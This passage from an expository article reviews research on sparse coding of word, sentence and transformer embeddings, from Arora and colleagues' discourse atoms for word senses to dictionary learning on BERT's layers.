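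The 2016 preprint gave different weights. Its argument used an embedding in which the dot product of two word vectors approximates their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance would predict. Let w₁ be r times as common as w₂. A word that occurs only near w₂ will occur near the merged word exactly as often as it did near w₂. But the merged word is 1 + r times as common as w₂ was, so the PMI drops by log(1 + r). By the same reasoning, it drops by log(1 + 1/r) for words that occur only near w₁. Arora and colleagues argued that these drops shorten each word's contribution without changing its direction much:

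v(new) ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v(w₁) + (1 − c₂ log(1 + r)) v(w₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants. They had already seen this pattern in an experiment. For 100 artificial words, the weight of the commoner word stayed near 1, while the weight of the rarer one was roughly 1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r. The individual weights were scattered around that line, with a correlation of 0.67.

The two versions differ most for rare senses. If one sense is ten times as common as the other, the 2016 formula gives weights of 1 and 0.5, and the 2018 theorem gives 0.91 and 0.09. If the two sense vectors are also perpendicular and equally long, the word's cosine similarity to its rarer sense is 0.45 by the 2016 formula and 0.10 by the 2018 theorem. In the first preprint, Arora and colleagues called the logarithm a good feature because it kept rare senses detectable despite noise. The 2018 version still mentions the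 logarithm, although Theorem 2 no longer contains one.

### Tests with artificial words

The true sense vectors of a word like "tie" are unknown, so Arora and colleagues began in 2016 with artificial ambiguous words, each made by merging a random pair of words. They trained a vector for each merged word, kept all other vectors fixed, and measured the cosine between the new vector and the plane through the two original words' vectors. The average cosine was 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The plane contains every weighted sum of the two original vectors, so this very close fit doesn't depend on any formula for the weights.

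Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Polysemy*, objected that one merged pair in an otherwise normal language is an unrealistically easy case. In English, most common words are ambiguous, and so are the words around them. The 2016 proof assumed that any other word occurs near only one of the two merged words. This is roughly true for a single random pair, but fails when much of the vocabulary is ambiguous. Mu and colleagues created between one and 5,000 artificial words, each by merging two to five real ones, and trained vectors for them with skip-gram. The fit to a weighted sum worsened quickly as the number of artificial words grew, and they called the linear hypothesis "fragile".

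Their setup may have exaggerated the problem, because they fixed the vectors of all the other words at their old values, although thousands of mergers would normally change those vectors too. They also ran each condition only once, for lack of computing power.

In the 2018 version, Arora and colleagues tested how well Theorem 2 holds as more words are given two unrelated meanings. They chose random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the corpus, trained vectors on the altered text and compared them with the theorem's predictions. The average cosine similarity between the actual and predicted vectors was about 0.9 with 10 pairs and about 0.75 with 30,000. The 30,000 pairs used 60,000 of the roughly 68,000 words in their Wikipedia embedding, so nearly every word had two unrelated meanings.

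Two random directions in 300 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so 0.75 is far above chance. The square of the cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the predicted direction. This share falls from about 81% with 10 pairs to 56% with 30,000, which leaves about 44% outside the predicted direction. Mu and colleagues were therefore right that the fit weakens as more words become ambiguous, though it remains substantial.

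These cosines are much better evidence for a weighted sum than for any particular weights. Suppose two word vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and their merged vector follows the 2016 formula exactly. Its cosine similarity to the 2018 prediction would still be about 0.93 or higher at every frequency ratio up to 100, because the more common word dominates both predictions. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore not enough to distinguish the two formulas, even though they have very different implications for how easily rare senses can be found.

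Arora and colleagues also tested real ambiguous words, using the senses listed in WordNet, a hand-made dictionary that groups words by meaning. They made a vector for each sense and measured the cosine between the word's own vector and the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding. By comparison, a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.13 with the span of five random vectors.

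This figure is close to the result for 30,000 artificial pairs, but it comes from a more lenient test. The weights can take whatever values fit best, and one sense vector similar to the word's vector would be enough for a high score. However, errors in the sense vectors would lower the score even if the linear claim were exactly true.

### Why the senses need shared atoms

Even if v(tie) is exactly a weighted sum of its sense vectors, v(tie) alone isn't enough to determine them. For example, the vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and of infinitely many other pairs.

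Arora and colleagues therefore split all the word vectors at once. "Trousers", "blouse" and the garment sense of "tie" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors should lie near one direction that stands for talk about clothing. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), which builds on this method, gives the example of "tie" and "bow", whose clothing senses should have similar vectors. A direction that helps reconstruct the vectors of many words is more likely to be a real component of "tie" than one fitted to "tie" alone.

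This is sparse coding with at most k atoms per word. In the model of text, a direction is also a topic that makes some words more likely than others, so Arora and colleagues call the atoms "atoms of discourse". To interpret an atom, one lists the words whose vectors are closest to it. Neither Murphy and colleagues nor Faruqui and colleagues had connected their atoms with word senses.

The main experiments used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The k-SVD algorithm learned a dictionary of about 2,000 atoms and represented each word with at most five of them. The dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary of about 68,000 words, so words must share atoms. With five atoms per word, the average atom helps to reconstruct about 170 words.

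With k at five, the method resembles clustering in which a word can belong to several groups to different degrees. If k were one, each word would belong to a single atom and the method would be ordinary clustering. Almost all the coefficients were positive, though Arora and colleagues did not require this. They suggest that the topics in which a word appears explain its uses better than the topics in which it doesn't. A word's five atoms also tended to be quite different from one another, which helps each stand for a separate sense.

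### What the atoms contain

These are the five atoms that the program chose for "tie" and for "spring", with some of the nearest words to each.

| Atom | "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
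| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The garment and the drawn match are easy to recognise among the atoms for "tie", but the match is split between two atoms, one for leagues and one for scores. The atom for wires may reflect the act of fastening, though its nearest words are about electrical cables rather than knots. The opera atom appears to be a mistake, and Arora and colleagues warn that the last atom or two for a word are often wrong. The results for "spring" are better, with atoms for the mechanical part and the source of water, but the season is spread over three atoms, for dates, flowers and weather.

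Of the five atoms for "bank", one is clearly about finance and one about rivers. Of the other three, one is nearest to "believe" and "own", one to "masjid" and "bazar", and one to "occult" and "freemasonry". A word's five atoms are therefore subjects that help to reconstruct its vector, and only some of them match a sense of the word.

An atom can reveal a sense that is missing from a dictionary. Arora and colleagues wrote a program that finds the Wikipedia sentences that best fit each atom of a word. For "ring", it found sentences about jewellery, wrestling, telephones and a circle of mushrooms, and one about commutative rings in algebra, a sense that WordNet did not list.

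Arora and colleagues also split the atoms by running sparse coding a second time, on the atoms instead of the words. They rebuilt each atom from at most two of 200 broader atoms. The atom for biochemistry, for example, combined one for biology and one for chemistry.

Because the dictionary that k-SVD finds can depend on its random start, Arora and colleagues ran it five times. About two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others, with a dot product above 0.85. Two atoms that close usually have the same ten nearest words. This suggests that most of the dictionary doesn't depend on the random start, though about a third of it may. They merged the five dictionaries, removing duplicates and unstable atoms, and got one of about the same size, which they took as a sign that 2,000 was roughly the right number of atoms.

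They also removed atoms that seemed to have no meaning. The main text of the 2016 preprint reports around 100 of these, while its appendix reports about 10% of a merged dictionary of 2,376 atoms, of which 2,095 remained. Some of the discarded atoms helped to reconstruct very many words, which suggests a general bias in the vectors. Others grouped the user names of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert, which are real regularities in the corpus but useless for a dictionary of English.

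*Multi-sense Definition Modeling using Word Sense Decompositions* (2019) applied the discourse-atom method to 50,000 words, again with at most five atoms per word, to help generate a separate definition for each sense. One of the atoms for "cabinet" represented furniture, so it would be expected to help reconstruct "dresser" too. *xSense* (2018) trained a sparse autoencoder modelled on SPINE and compared the columns of its decoder matrix to discourse atoms, because both are components from which word vectors are built.

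### The police lineup test

To measure how well the atoms capture senses, Arora and colleagues devised a test that people can also take. They had students collect 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in all, and describe each sense with eight related words. The tool or weapon sense of "axe", for example, became "handle, harvest, cutting, split, tool, wood, battle, chop". Each question gives the program a word and 20 of these descriptions, and the program has to pick out the ones that describe senses of that word. The rest belong to other words.

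In the 2018 version, when a program picked four descriptions per word, 65% of its choices were correct (precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random choices would give about 18% precision and 20% recall, since a word has 3.5 senses on average.

Ten graduate students took parts of the same test in 2016. The five native speakers of English averaged 85% precision and 79% recall, and the five non-native speakers averaged 74% and 54%. The 2016 version of the program scored 76% and 50% when it picked only two descriptions per word, which is why Arora and colleagues compare it to a non-native speaker. The comparison is rough because so few people took the test, and the non-native speakers' precision ranged from 51% to 94%.

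Arora and colleagues also tried three existing programs that find a word's senses by clustering a network of words that occur together. These did little better than chance, partly because many of their clusters were coherent subjects unrelated to the word in question, such as "dog", "dogs" and "breed" for "abstract". The programs were designed to sort web search results, where such clusters do no harm because a search for "abstract" does not return pages about dogs. The poor scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a clustering method adapted to the lineup would do.

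The type of embedding made little difference, except for Murphy's NNSE vectors. In the 2016 results, atoms from GloVe vectors scored less than one percentage point lower on both precision and recall than atoms from the embedding that Arora and colleagues had designed. Those from word2vec scored 2.3 points lower on precision and 4.9 lower on recall, and NNSE scored 23 points lower on each. The senses are therefore not specific to Arora and colleagues' embedding.

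A more serious problem is that Mu and colleagues matched the 2016 method on the lineup test using only ordinary word2vec vectors, with one vector per word and no atoms. They attributed this partly to how the 2016 method scores a description. It adds the eight words' similarity to an atom and their similarity to the ambiguous word itself, and the second similarity can identify many true senses without the atoms. All the methods tended to get the same questions right and the same ones wrong.

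If v(tie) is a weighted sum of its senses, it should be fairly similar both to words about clothing and to words about football, so the linear claim gives reason to expect plain word2vec to succeed. Mu and colleagues explain its success this way. But the result makes the test much weaker evidence for discourse atoms, because a program can pass it without using them.

### Sorting sentences instead of splitting vectors

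Mu and colleagues proposed a method that uses the sentences in which a word occurs. It leaves the word out of each sentence and represents the sentence by the three directions that capture the most variation among the other words' vectors. Those three directions typically accounted for at least 45% of the variation, although a sentence had about 21 words. Mu and colleagues estimated that even four directions would capture only about 20% of the variation among the vectors of 21 random words.

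Mu and colleagues represented each sentence as a three-dimensional slice of the 300-dimensional space. They conjectured that when sentences use a word in the same sense, their slices nearly share a line. They checked this on "typhoon", which has only one sense. Its vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the slices from its 14,829 sentences, compared with 0.31 for random sentences. For "crane", the slices from sentences about birds met along one line, and those from sentences about machines met along another.

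Their algorithm, K-Grassmeans, uses this to sort sentences. It starts with K random lines, assigns each sentence to the line nearest its slice, moves each line to fit its sentences better, and repeats the last two steps. For "columbia" with K set to five, the groups matched the Canadian province, the record company, the university, the federal district and the river. Each word gets its own lines, so the method is not limited to 2,000 shared subjects. But it has to process the sentences for every word, whereas Arora's method needs only the finished vectors.

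*SemEval-2010 Task 14* (Manandhar, Klapaftis and colleagues, 2010) provides a public benchmark for comparing the two methods. Programs group sentences containing one of 50 nouns or 50 verbs by the word's sense, and the results are scored in two ways. The V-measure is high if each group contains only one sense and each sense falls into only one group. The paired F-score measures how well the program and the human labels agree on which pairs of sentences for a word belong together.

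| Method | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences in one group | 0 | 63.5 |
| Random, four groups | 4.4 | 31.9 |
| Arora and colleagues, two groups | 6.1 | 58.6 |
| Mu and colleagues, two groups | 7.3 | 57.1 |
| Arora and colleagues, five groups | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| Mu and colleagues, five groups | 14.5 | 44.1 |

For the same number of groups, Arora's method has the higher F-score and Mu's the higher V-measure. The text of the 2018 paper reverses these results, but its table is clear. The differences between the methods are small compared with the effect of going from two groups to five, which raises one measure and lowers the other.

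Neither score is impressive, since a program that puts all the sentences for a word into one group, and so distinguishes no senses, gets a better F-score than either method. Manandhar and colleagues reported that none of the 26 programs entered in 2010 beat that program's F-score, and concluded that the field lacked an unbiased measure. HyperAI's leaderboard *Word Sense Induction On Semeval 2010 Wsi 1* lists a later, higher-scoring system based on BERT, with a V-measure of 40.4 and an F-score of 71.3. BERT gives a word a different embedding in each context, so the system doesn't have to recover the senses from a single sum.

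### Rare senses and a fixed allowance

A dictionary of 2,000 atoms is small for the senses of English. Mu and colleagues cite a count of 26,896 ambiguous words in WordNet with an average of 4.77 senses each, or about 128,000 word-sense pairs. Many of these can share an atom, as the clothing senses of "tie" and "bow" do. But two senses of the same word that belong to one broad subject will probably share an atom too, so the atoms can't be used to distinguish them. Mu and colleagues give the example of "air", which can mean a live broadcast ("you're on the air"), the region above the ground ("air force"), or a mixture of gases, as in a sentence about the smell of empty shells. Of the methods they tested, only theirs distinguished all three senses.

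How much this matters depends on how finely one wants to distinguish senses. The 2010 benchmark splits the noun "guarantee" into four senses, all of which Mu and colleagues thought simply meant a formal promise. A method with coarse atoms would score lower for merging them, though many readers would merge them too.

Rare senses are a more serious problem. Under Theorem 2, a sense that makes up 2% of a word's uses has a weight of 0.02. In the test with 30,000 artificial pairs, the prediction error was about two thirds as long as the whole vector. A contribution of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from an error of that size, and sparse coding would gain almost nothing by using one of five atoms for it. The logarithmic formula of 2016 would give such senses more weight, but even that weight falls to zero once the main sense is 100 times as frequent. One of the lineup questions that every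 method got wrong was "bat" in the sense of fluttering one's eyelashes, which is rare in Wikipedia.

With k fixed at five, "typhoon" can use as many atoms as "spring", even though it has only one sense. The atoms it doesn't need for that sense are used to reduce the remaining error, which may be how "tie" ended up with the opera atom. Arora and colleagues tried allowing more atoms for frequent words, because these tend to have more senses, but this worked no better. For the lineup test, they dropped atoms with small coefficients, using a threshold of about 0.1 for the most frequent words and 0.3 for the least frequent. This removes some errors, but it also removes any rare sense that had an atom.

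They also found that the method worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech. To make a dictionary, they suggested showing a person the 20 atoms closest to a word, along with sample sentences, instead of relying on the five that sparse coding selects. The longer list usually included most of the senses missing from those five, and people are better at recognising a sense than at thinking of one unaided.

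## From word vectors to the inner layers of networks

Sparse coding needs only a collection of vectors, which don't have to represent words. A running network produces a vector at every layer for every input, and from 2016 onwards researchers collected these inner vectors and learned dictionaries for them. Because the later layers turn an inner vector into the network's output, researchers can also change the vector and see whether the output changes as expected, a test that a table of word vectors doesn't allow.

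### Faces and captions

In *Decoding the Thought Vector*, Gabriel Goh (2016) applied sparse coding to two networks, each with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a photograph into a list of numbers. Using only that list, the decoder redraws the photograph in one network and writes a caption in the other. Geoffrey Hinton had called such lists "thought vectors".

Goh started from an observation about autoencoders trained on faces. If the vectors of several photographs of smiling people are averaged and the average is added to the vector for another face, the decoder produces that face with a smile. The average decoded on its own gives a generic face with a toothy grin on a grey background. Since some directions seemed to have meanings, Goh conjectured that the whole vector might be a sum of such directions.

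A sum alone isn't enough to determine its parts, as with the senses of "tie". Dot products would recover the coefficients if the atoms were all perpendicular, but there can't be more perpendicular atoms than dimensions.

Goh argued that a vector can hold many more atoms than that if only a few are present at once and the atoms are different enough from one another. The three atoms from the earlier sparse-coding example, which lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, show why. If their coefficients can't be negative and at most two atoms are present, the vector lies along one atom or between two neighbouring ones. Only one code then fits the vector, so its two coordinates are enough to determine which of the three atoms are present and how strongly. A vector can generally hold more atoms when fewer are present at once.

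Goh compares this to tagging photographs. Each photograph gets a few tags, such as "sunglasses", "facial hair" and "blonde", from a long list, and most of the information is in which tags it has. The argument shows only that a network could store information this way. To find out whether networks do, Goh used k-SVD to learn dictionaries from the two networks' vectors.

Goh rebuilt each photograph of a face from a growing number of atoms. The first few gave a generic face, and later ones added the details that made it recognisable. Adding single atoms to a face's vector changed the angle of the head, the lighting, the expression, the facial hair or the shape of the face. Goh also searched the training photographs for those that used a given atom. The photographs for one atom showed faces lit strongly from the front, those for another showed people in sunglasses, and those for a third showed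 people whom Goh described as fans of heavy metal.

The captioning network, NeuralTalk2, captioned a photograph of a woman with a dog "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen". Goh labelled the atoms in the photograph's code "dog", "woman at counter", "woman in front of cake" and "holding a cat". The vector therefore contained the dog, even though the decoder produced the word "cat". Another photograph showed a keyboard and some Lego figures, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. Its code contained one atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders. The encoder had apparently represented the figures as skateboarders, and the decoder had left them out of the caption.

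Goh found that the decoder often dropped one of two ideas that had rarely appeared together in its training data. When Goh combined an atom for statues with one for snowboarding, the decoder produced "a statue of a man riding a horse". The network's training data had included no statue of a snowboarder. Other atoms worked as modifiers. One added "a group of", and another seemed to count up to four. Goh could not explain why the counting atom also turned "airplanes" into "knives".

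The face atoms had meaningful effects with both positive and negative coefficients, while the caption atoms had mostly positive coefficients, and the few negative ones were small and hard to interpret. Goh attributes this difference to an activation function that removes negative values from the captioner's vector, so the captioner's decoder had never received any.

Adding an atom to a face's code and looking at the output is better evidence than a list of top images, because it shows that the decoder responds to the atom. But Goh chose the examples, did not count how many atoms made sense, and did not compare the atoms with random directions. Adding almost any vector to the code will change the face somehow, so the atoms are special only if they change one recognisable thing at a time and random directions do not.

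Goh also asked whether the sparse structure comes from the data or from a feature of the network's design, such as its activation function. Two further questions were whether the structure exists in every layer or only at the bottleneck between an encoder and a decoder, and whether sparse coding describes how the network really represents its data or only approximates it.

### A score for sentence vectors

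Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, applied Goh's method to sentences and measured the results. They used an autoencoder that compresses a sentence into 500 numbers and reconstructs the sentence from them. They trained one version on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue and another on more than 600,000 photo captions. They then used k-SVD to learn 2,000 atoms and rebuild each sentence's vector from at most 100, 50, 20 or 15 of them.

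The word intrusion test needs human judges, so Trifonov and colleagues devised an automatic measure. For each dimension d, they took the n = 10 sentences with the highest values and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs:

coh(d) = 2/(n(n − 1)) Σ sim(xₚ, x_q),

where the sum runs over every pair of sentences. A network's score is the average over all its dimensions. In one version of the measure, the similarity is the negative of a distance, which depends on how far the words of one sentence would have to move in word2vec's space to become the words of the other. Scores closer to zero are therefore better.

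One dimension scored −2.32, and its top captions all described something lying on something else, such as a cat on a suitcase. Another scored −2.83, with captions that mostly described parked vehicles but also included food in a bowl. A third had no visible pattern and scored −3.12, which is also the average similarity of two random captions. The average for two random sentences of film dialogue is −2.06.

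Trifonov and colleagues also scored ten randomly chosen sentences with a nonzero value on the dimension to see how quickly the pattern fades.

| Vectors | Captions, top ten | Captions, random ten | Film dialogue, top ten | Film dialogue, random ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 500 numbers | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| k-SVD, up to 100 atoms | −3.08 | −3.11 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| k-SVD, up to 15 atoms | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
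| Trained to be sparse, 15 values | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |

k-SVD helped with captions when each sentence could use only a few atoms, and the average atom became almost as coherent as the dimension for parked vehicles. With film dialogue, k-SVD was no better than the original vectors at any setting. Captions are short and follow a few simple patterns, while film dialogue is much more varied, so the gain may depend on having narrow data. Sentences picked at random from those that used the same atom were only slightly more alike than any two sentences, so any meaning the atoms had was mostly in the sentences that used them most strongly.

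The last row of the table is for an autoencoder trained with a layer that keeps only the 15 largest values. It did better than k-SVD on film dialogue. Trifonov and colleagues suggest that this is because the network learns useful sparse features as part of its own task, whereas k-SVD only reconstructs vectors that have already been learned. However, the constraint changes the network, so we can infer little from this result about how an ordinary network represents sentences.

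Trifonov and colleagues also tested the film-dialogue vectors on 11 tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, and every k-SVD version scored below the original vectors on all of them. For example, accuracy at sorting questions by the kind of answer they need fell from 77.6% to 70.2% when each vector was coded with up to 15 atoms. Faruqui and colleagues had found the opposite for word vectors, where longer sparse codes usually improved the results.

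### Word factors that can be added and subtracted

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues returned to word embeddings with a version of sparse coding that others soon applied to transformers. It has an L1 penalty and allows no negative coefficients. They called the atoms "word factors" and named each one based on its most important words, usually one or two hundred of them. For example, they called factor 59 "medical" because its top words included "hospital", "physician" and "nurse".

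The GloVe vector for "apple" contained four main factors, named "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The vector for "China" contained factors for countries, Chinese places and pottery, the last because the training text did not distinguish "China" from "china". Some factors were grammatical. The vector for "won" combined a past-tense factor with factors for matches, awards and sports.

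Some surprising factors reflected the training text or the embedding method. In GloVe vectors trained on a large crawl of the web, "king" had a factor for bedding, presumably because of king-size beds. It lacked this factor in GloVe vectors trained only on Wikipedia, where Zhang and colleagues found that "king" occurred near the top royal words more than 30 times as often as near the top bedding words. In fastText, which builds word vectors partly from groups of letters, "sing" had a strong factor for verb forms like "singing", probably because it ends in "ing".

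They also edited word vectors by adding or subtracting factors. The factors had length one and the word vectors had an average length of about 7.2, so they multiplied each factor by four to make it a substantial part of the vector. They then looked up the nearest word to the result:

king + 4 × female → queen

good + 4 × superlative → best

hospital + 4 × vehicle → ambulance

soldier − 4 × military → man.

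These edits show that the directions have consistent meanings within the embedding. The edits resemble the earlier arithmetic with "king", "man" and "woman", except that they use a single learned direction instead of the difference between two words. Zhang and colleagues listed eight successful edits and did not report how often edits failed.

The analogy test provides a larger sample. The usual method, adding and subtracting word vectors, often gives a word with roughly the right meaning but the wrong form. Given "bad" and "worse", for example, it pairs "cheap" with "cheapest" instead of "cheaper". Zhang and colleagues grouped factors that tended to be active for the same words, and added the condition that the answer must have a high enough value on the group relevant to that kind of question. For a gender question, the answer must have a higher value on the "female" group than the male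 words do.

With this condition, overall accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and from 74.4% to 75.9% for fastText, although GloVe did worse on two of the 14 kinds of question. The comparison favours the new method, because it uses information about the whole category of question, while the usual method uses only the three words in the question. Still, the condition would not have helped if the factors had been unrelated to gender, tense or comparison.

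Zhang and colleagues could not interpret somewhat less than 10% of the factors. Some of these were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to collect rare words regardless of their meaning. The researchers thought closer study might explain some of these factors, and others might result from training the dictionary on common words more often than on rare ones. They named the factors themselves, and nobody else checked the names. The word intrusion tests had used independent judges, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

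### Contextual embeddings

A transformer's contextual embeddings of a word vary with the sentence, so they can separate the word's senses. In 2020, Gábor Berend's *Sparsity Makes Sense* applied sparse coding to these embeddings to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses. The method uses text with hand-labelled senses to learn which atoms tend to be active with each sense. It then gives a word in a new sentence the sense that best matches the word's active atoms. A follow-up, *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD by Aligning Sparse Contextualized Word Representations* (2023), extended the approach to several languages.

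Arora and colleagues had tried to recover senses without labels, and hoped that single atoms would correspond to senses. Berend's method only requires that the combination of active atoms differ from one sense to another, so it can work well even if no single atom has a meaning that a person could name.

Zhang and colleagues had mentioned that their method seemed to work on transformers. Two of them, Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen, helped carry out a fuller study, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers learned a dictionary for BERT, the Google model in which Bolukbasi and colleagues had found neurons whose meaning changed with the corpus, and called the atoms "transformer factors". Their version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each word, or piece of a word, by 768 numbers at every layer.

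Yun and colleagues pooled the vectors from different layers and learned a single dictionary for them. This makes sense because a transformer's skip connections add each layer's input to its output, so information that an early layer adds can pass through the later ones, and the same direction may keep its meaning. A shared dictionary also makes it possible to follow one factor from layer to layer. In practice, Yun and colleagues used every second layer, according to *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, a blog post by credwood, who adapted the code.

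As in Zhang's study, the program used an L1 penalty and nonnegative coefficients, and found the codes with FISTA. It gave common words such as "the" less weight when it updated the dictionary, so they would not dominate it. Yun and colleagues tried penalties between 0.03 and 3 and chose 0.27. Training took 200,000 steps, or about two days on one graphics card.

### How large was the dictionary?

Yun and colleagues write that there are typically more factors than dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. Their appendix gives the number of dimensions (768) and the penalty, but not the number of factors. The factors they made public are numbered 0 to 531. If these are all of them, the dictionary has 532 factors, fewer than the 768 dimensions, which makes it undercomplete. Anthropic researchers described it as undercomplete in 2023.

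Yun and colleagues' dictionary has 532 atoms for 768 dimensions, so it can't test Goh's argument that a vector can hold more atoms than it has dimensions. Its atoms span at most 532 dimensions, which leaves at least 236 that it can't reconstruct. Yun and colleagues do not report how closely it reconstructs BERT's vectors. A small dictionary may also have to combine several patterns in one factor, as Murphy and colleagues suspected of their 50-dimensional word vectors.

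### Following a factor through the layers

Yun and colleagues measured where in the network a factor is strongest by averaging its 1,000 largest coefficients in each layer, which gave an importance score for that layer. The scores form a fairly smooth curve when plotted against the layer number. Some factors peak in the early layers and then slowly decline, while others build up and peak after layer 6. They saw no clear pattern when they made the same plot for single coordinates of BERT's vectors.

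They took the smooth curves as evidence that BERT keeps what it learns early on about a word and gradually builds up more abstract information. But despite its name, the score measures only how strongly a factor appears, not how much it matters to BERT's predictions.

Yun and colleagues sorted the factors into three levels. Low-level factors peak early and usually stand for one meaning of a word. Middle-level factors represent patterns within a phrase or sentence, and high-level factors represent patterns across longer passages. The curves for the middle and high levels look alike, so the researchers had to separate these factors by hand. In the blog post, credwood suggests also learning a dictionary from the vectors between each attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it, which might help to distinguish the two levels.

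### The word "left"

Factor 30 is their best example of a low-level factor. In layer 0, before BERT has taken the sentence into account, the factor's top examples included "left" in all its uses, such as "left wing", "left hand" and "he left his family". In layer 2 most of the top examples were about someone leaving, and by layer 4 all of them seemed to be.

Yun and colleagues then tested the factor on the Brown corpus, English text in which people have marked each word's part of speech. They collected the sentences that contain "left" and separated its uses as a verb from its other uses. In layer 0 the factor's average activation was the same for both groups. In layer 2 it was higher for the verbs, and in layer 4 the two groups hardly overlapped. They then fitted a simple classifier that used only the factor's activation in layer 4. They compared it with a version of BERT trained further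 to label parts of speech, and with an older part-of-speech labeling program.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 30 in layer 4 | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| BERT trained to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Older tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. The lead over the specially trained BERT is only 0.2 points, and Yun and colleagues don't say how many sentences they tested, so the two may be equally good. The other programs also had a harder task, because they were trained to label every word, while the classifier for factor 30 only had to handle "left".

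Even so, this is the strongest result in the study. It covers every use of "left" in the corpus, including those where the factor is weakly active, so it does not rely only on top examples. It resembles Radford's finding that one neuron held nearly all of a network's usable information about sentiment. The study does not compare factor 30 with a classifier that uses all 768 of BERT's numbers, which would show how much of the information is in the factor. It also does not compare the factor with the best single coordinate, which would show whether the dictionary was needed to find that information.

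The test distinguishes verbs from other parts of speech, which isn't quite the same as distinguishing senses. Yun and colleagues describe factor 30 as "leaving, exiting", but the 15 examples they list from layer 4 include a man who "left everything to his son", a story "left unfinished" and a government that "left thousands unemployed". In these three, "left" is a verb but doesn't mean going away, so the factor may represent the verb "left" in general.

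Other low-level factors are less consistent than their labels suggest. Factor 33 is supposed to represent light in the sense of what makes objects visible. Its 15 listed examples include a light-brown car, a light-industrial building and three people or groups shown in a "sympathetic" or "unflattering" light. In the published version, Yun and colleagues call the light-brown car a rare exception. The factor may instead respond mainly to the word "light" and distinguish only some of its senses.

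Some low-level factors respond to more than one word. Factor 47 responds to "tree", "trees", "plant" and "plants", so it groups words with related meanings much as a discourse atom does.

### Sentence patterns

For the middle level, Yun and colleagues described the pattern that each of ten factors seemed to represent. They then counted how many of each factor's top 200 examples fitted its description in layers 4, 6, 8 and 10. These are five of the ten factors.

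| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurement repeated in another unit, in parentheses | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| An institution followed by its abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |
| A list of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The years of a sports season | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95.5% |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

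The factor for measurements responds to parts of a pattern in earlier layers and to the whole pattern only later. In layer 4 its top examples include goal scorers followed by a number in parentheses, and in layer 6 film characters followed by the actor's name in parentheses. In layer 10 it responds to text such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". Yun and colleagues would probably not have found this with a probe, since nobody would have thought to train a classifier for converted units.

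The high percentages show that the strongest examples fit the description, but they don't measure whether text that fits the description usually activates the factor. The researchers had also written the descriptions after looking at top examples.

A description can fit all the examples and still be too broad. Yun and colleagues label factor 99 "past tense", and nearly all the verbs in its 15 listed examples are in the past tense. But the examples are also all about a critic, magazine, record company or similar body that ranked, described or released something, as in "Rolling Stone ranked" and "Columbia Records released". If the factor represented the past tense in general, we would expect the examples to include other past events too, such as someone walking, dying or winning a match.

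For one factor, Yun and colleagues tested their description on new text as well as looking at top examples. Factor 35 appeared to respond to several adjectives in a row. Its strongest example in layer 8 came from a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They edited this sentence and measured the factor's activation for each version.

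| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives replaced by a marker for an unknown word | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

A new sentence that described a book as "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" scored 7.9. Yun and colleagues concluded that the factor does represent consecutive adjectives, because text closer to this pattern activated it more strongly.

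The factor seems to respond to expressions of opinion as well as to lists of adjectives. The sentence with neutral adjectives has a longer list than the one with three adjectives removed, but it activates the factor less (6.2 against 7.8). Replacing positive adjectives with negative ones also makes less difference than replacing them with neutral ones. A response to opinion would fit the factor's top examples, which come mostly from reviews. Testing factors with edited text is useful here because the top examples alone could not distinguish this from a response to lists of adjectives only.

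### Patterns across longer passages

A high-level factor depends on many words, so it can be hard to see what activates it. Yun and colleagues used a method called LIME to find out. It makes many copies of a passage, replaces random words in each copy with a marker for an unknown word, and records the factor's activation each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the activation from which words remain. Removing a word with a large positive weight usually lowers the activation.

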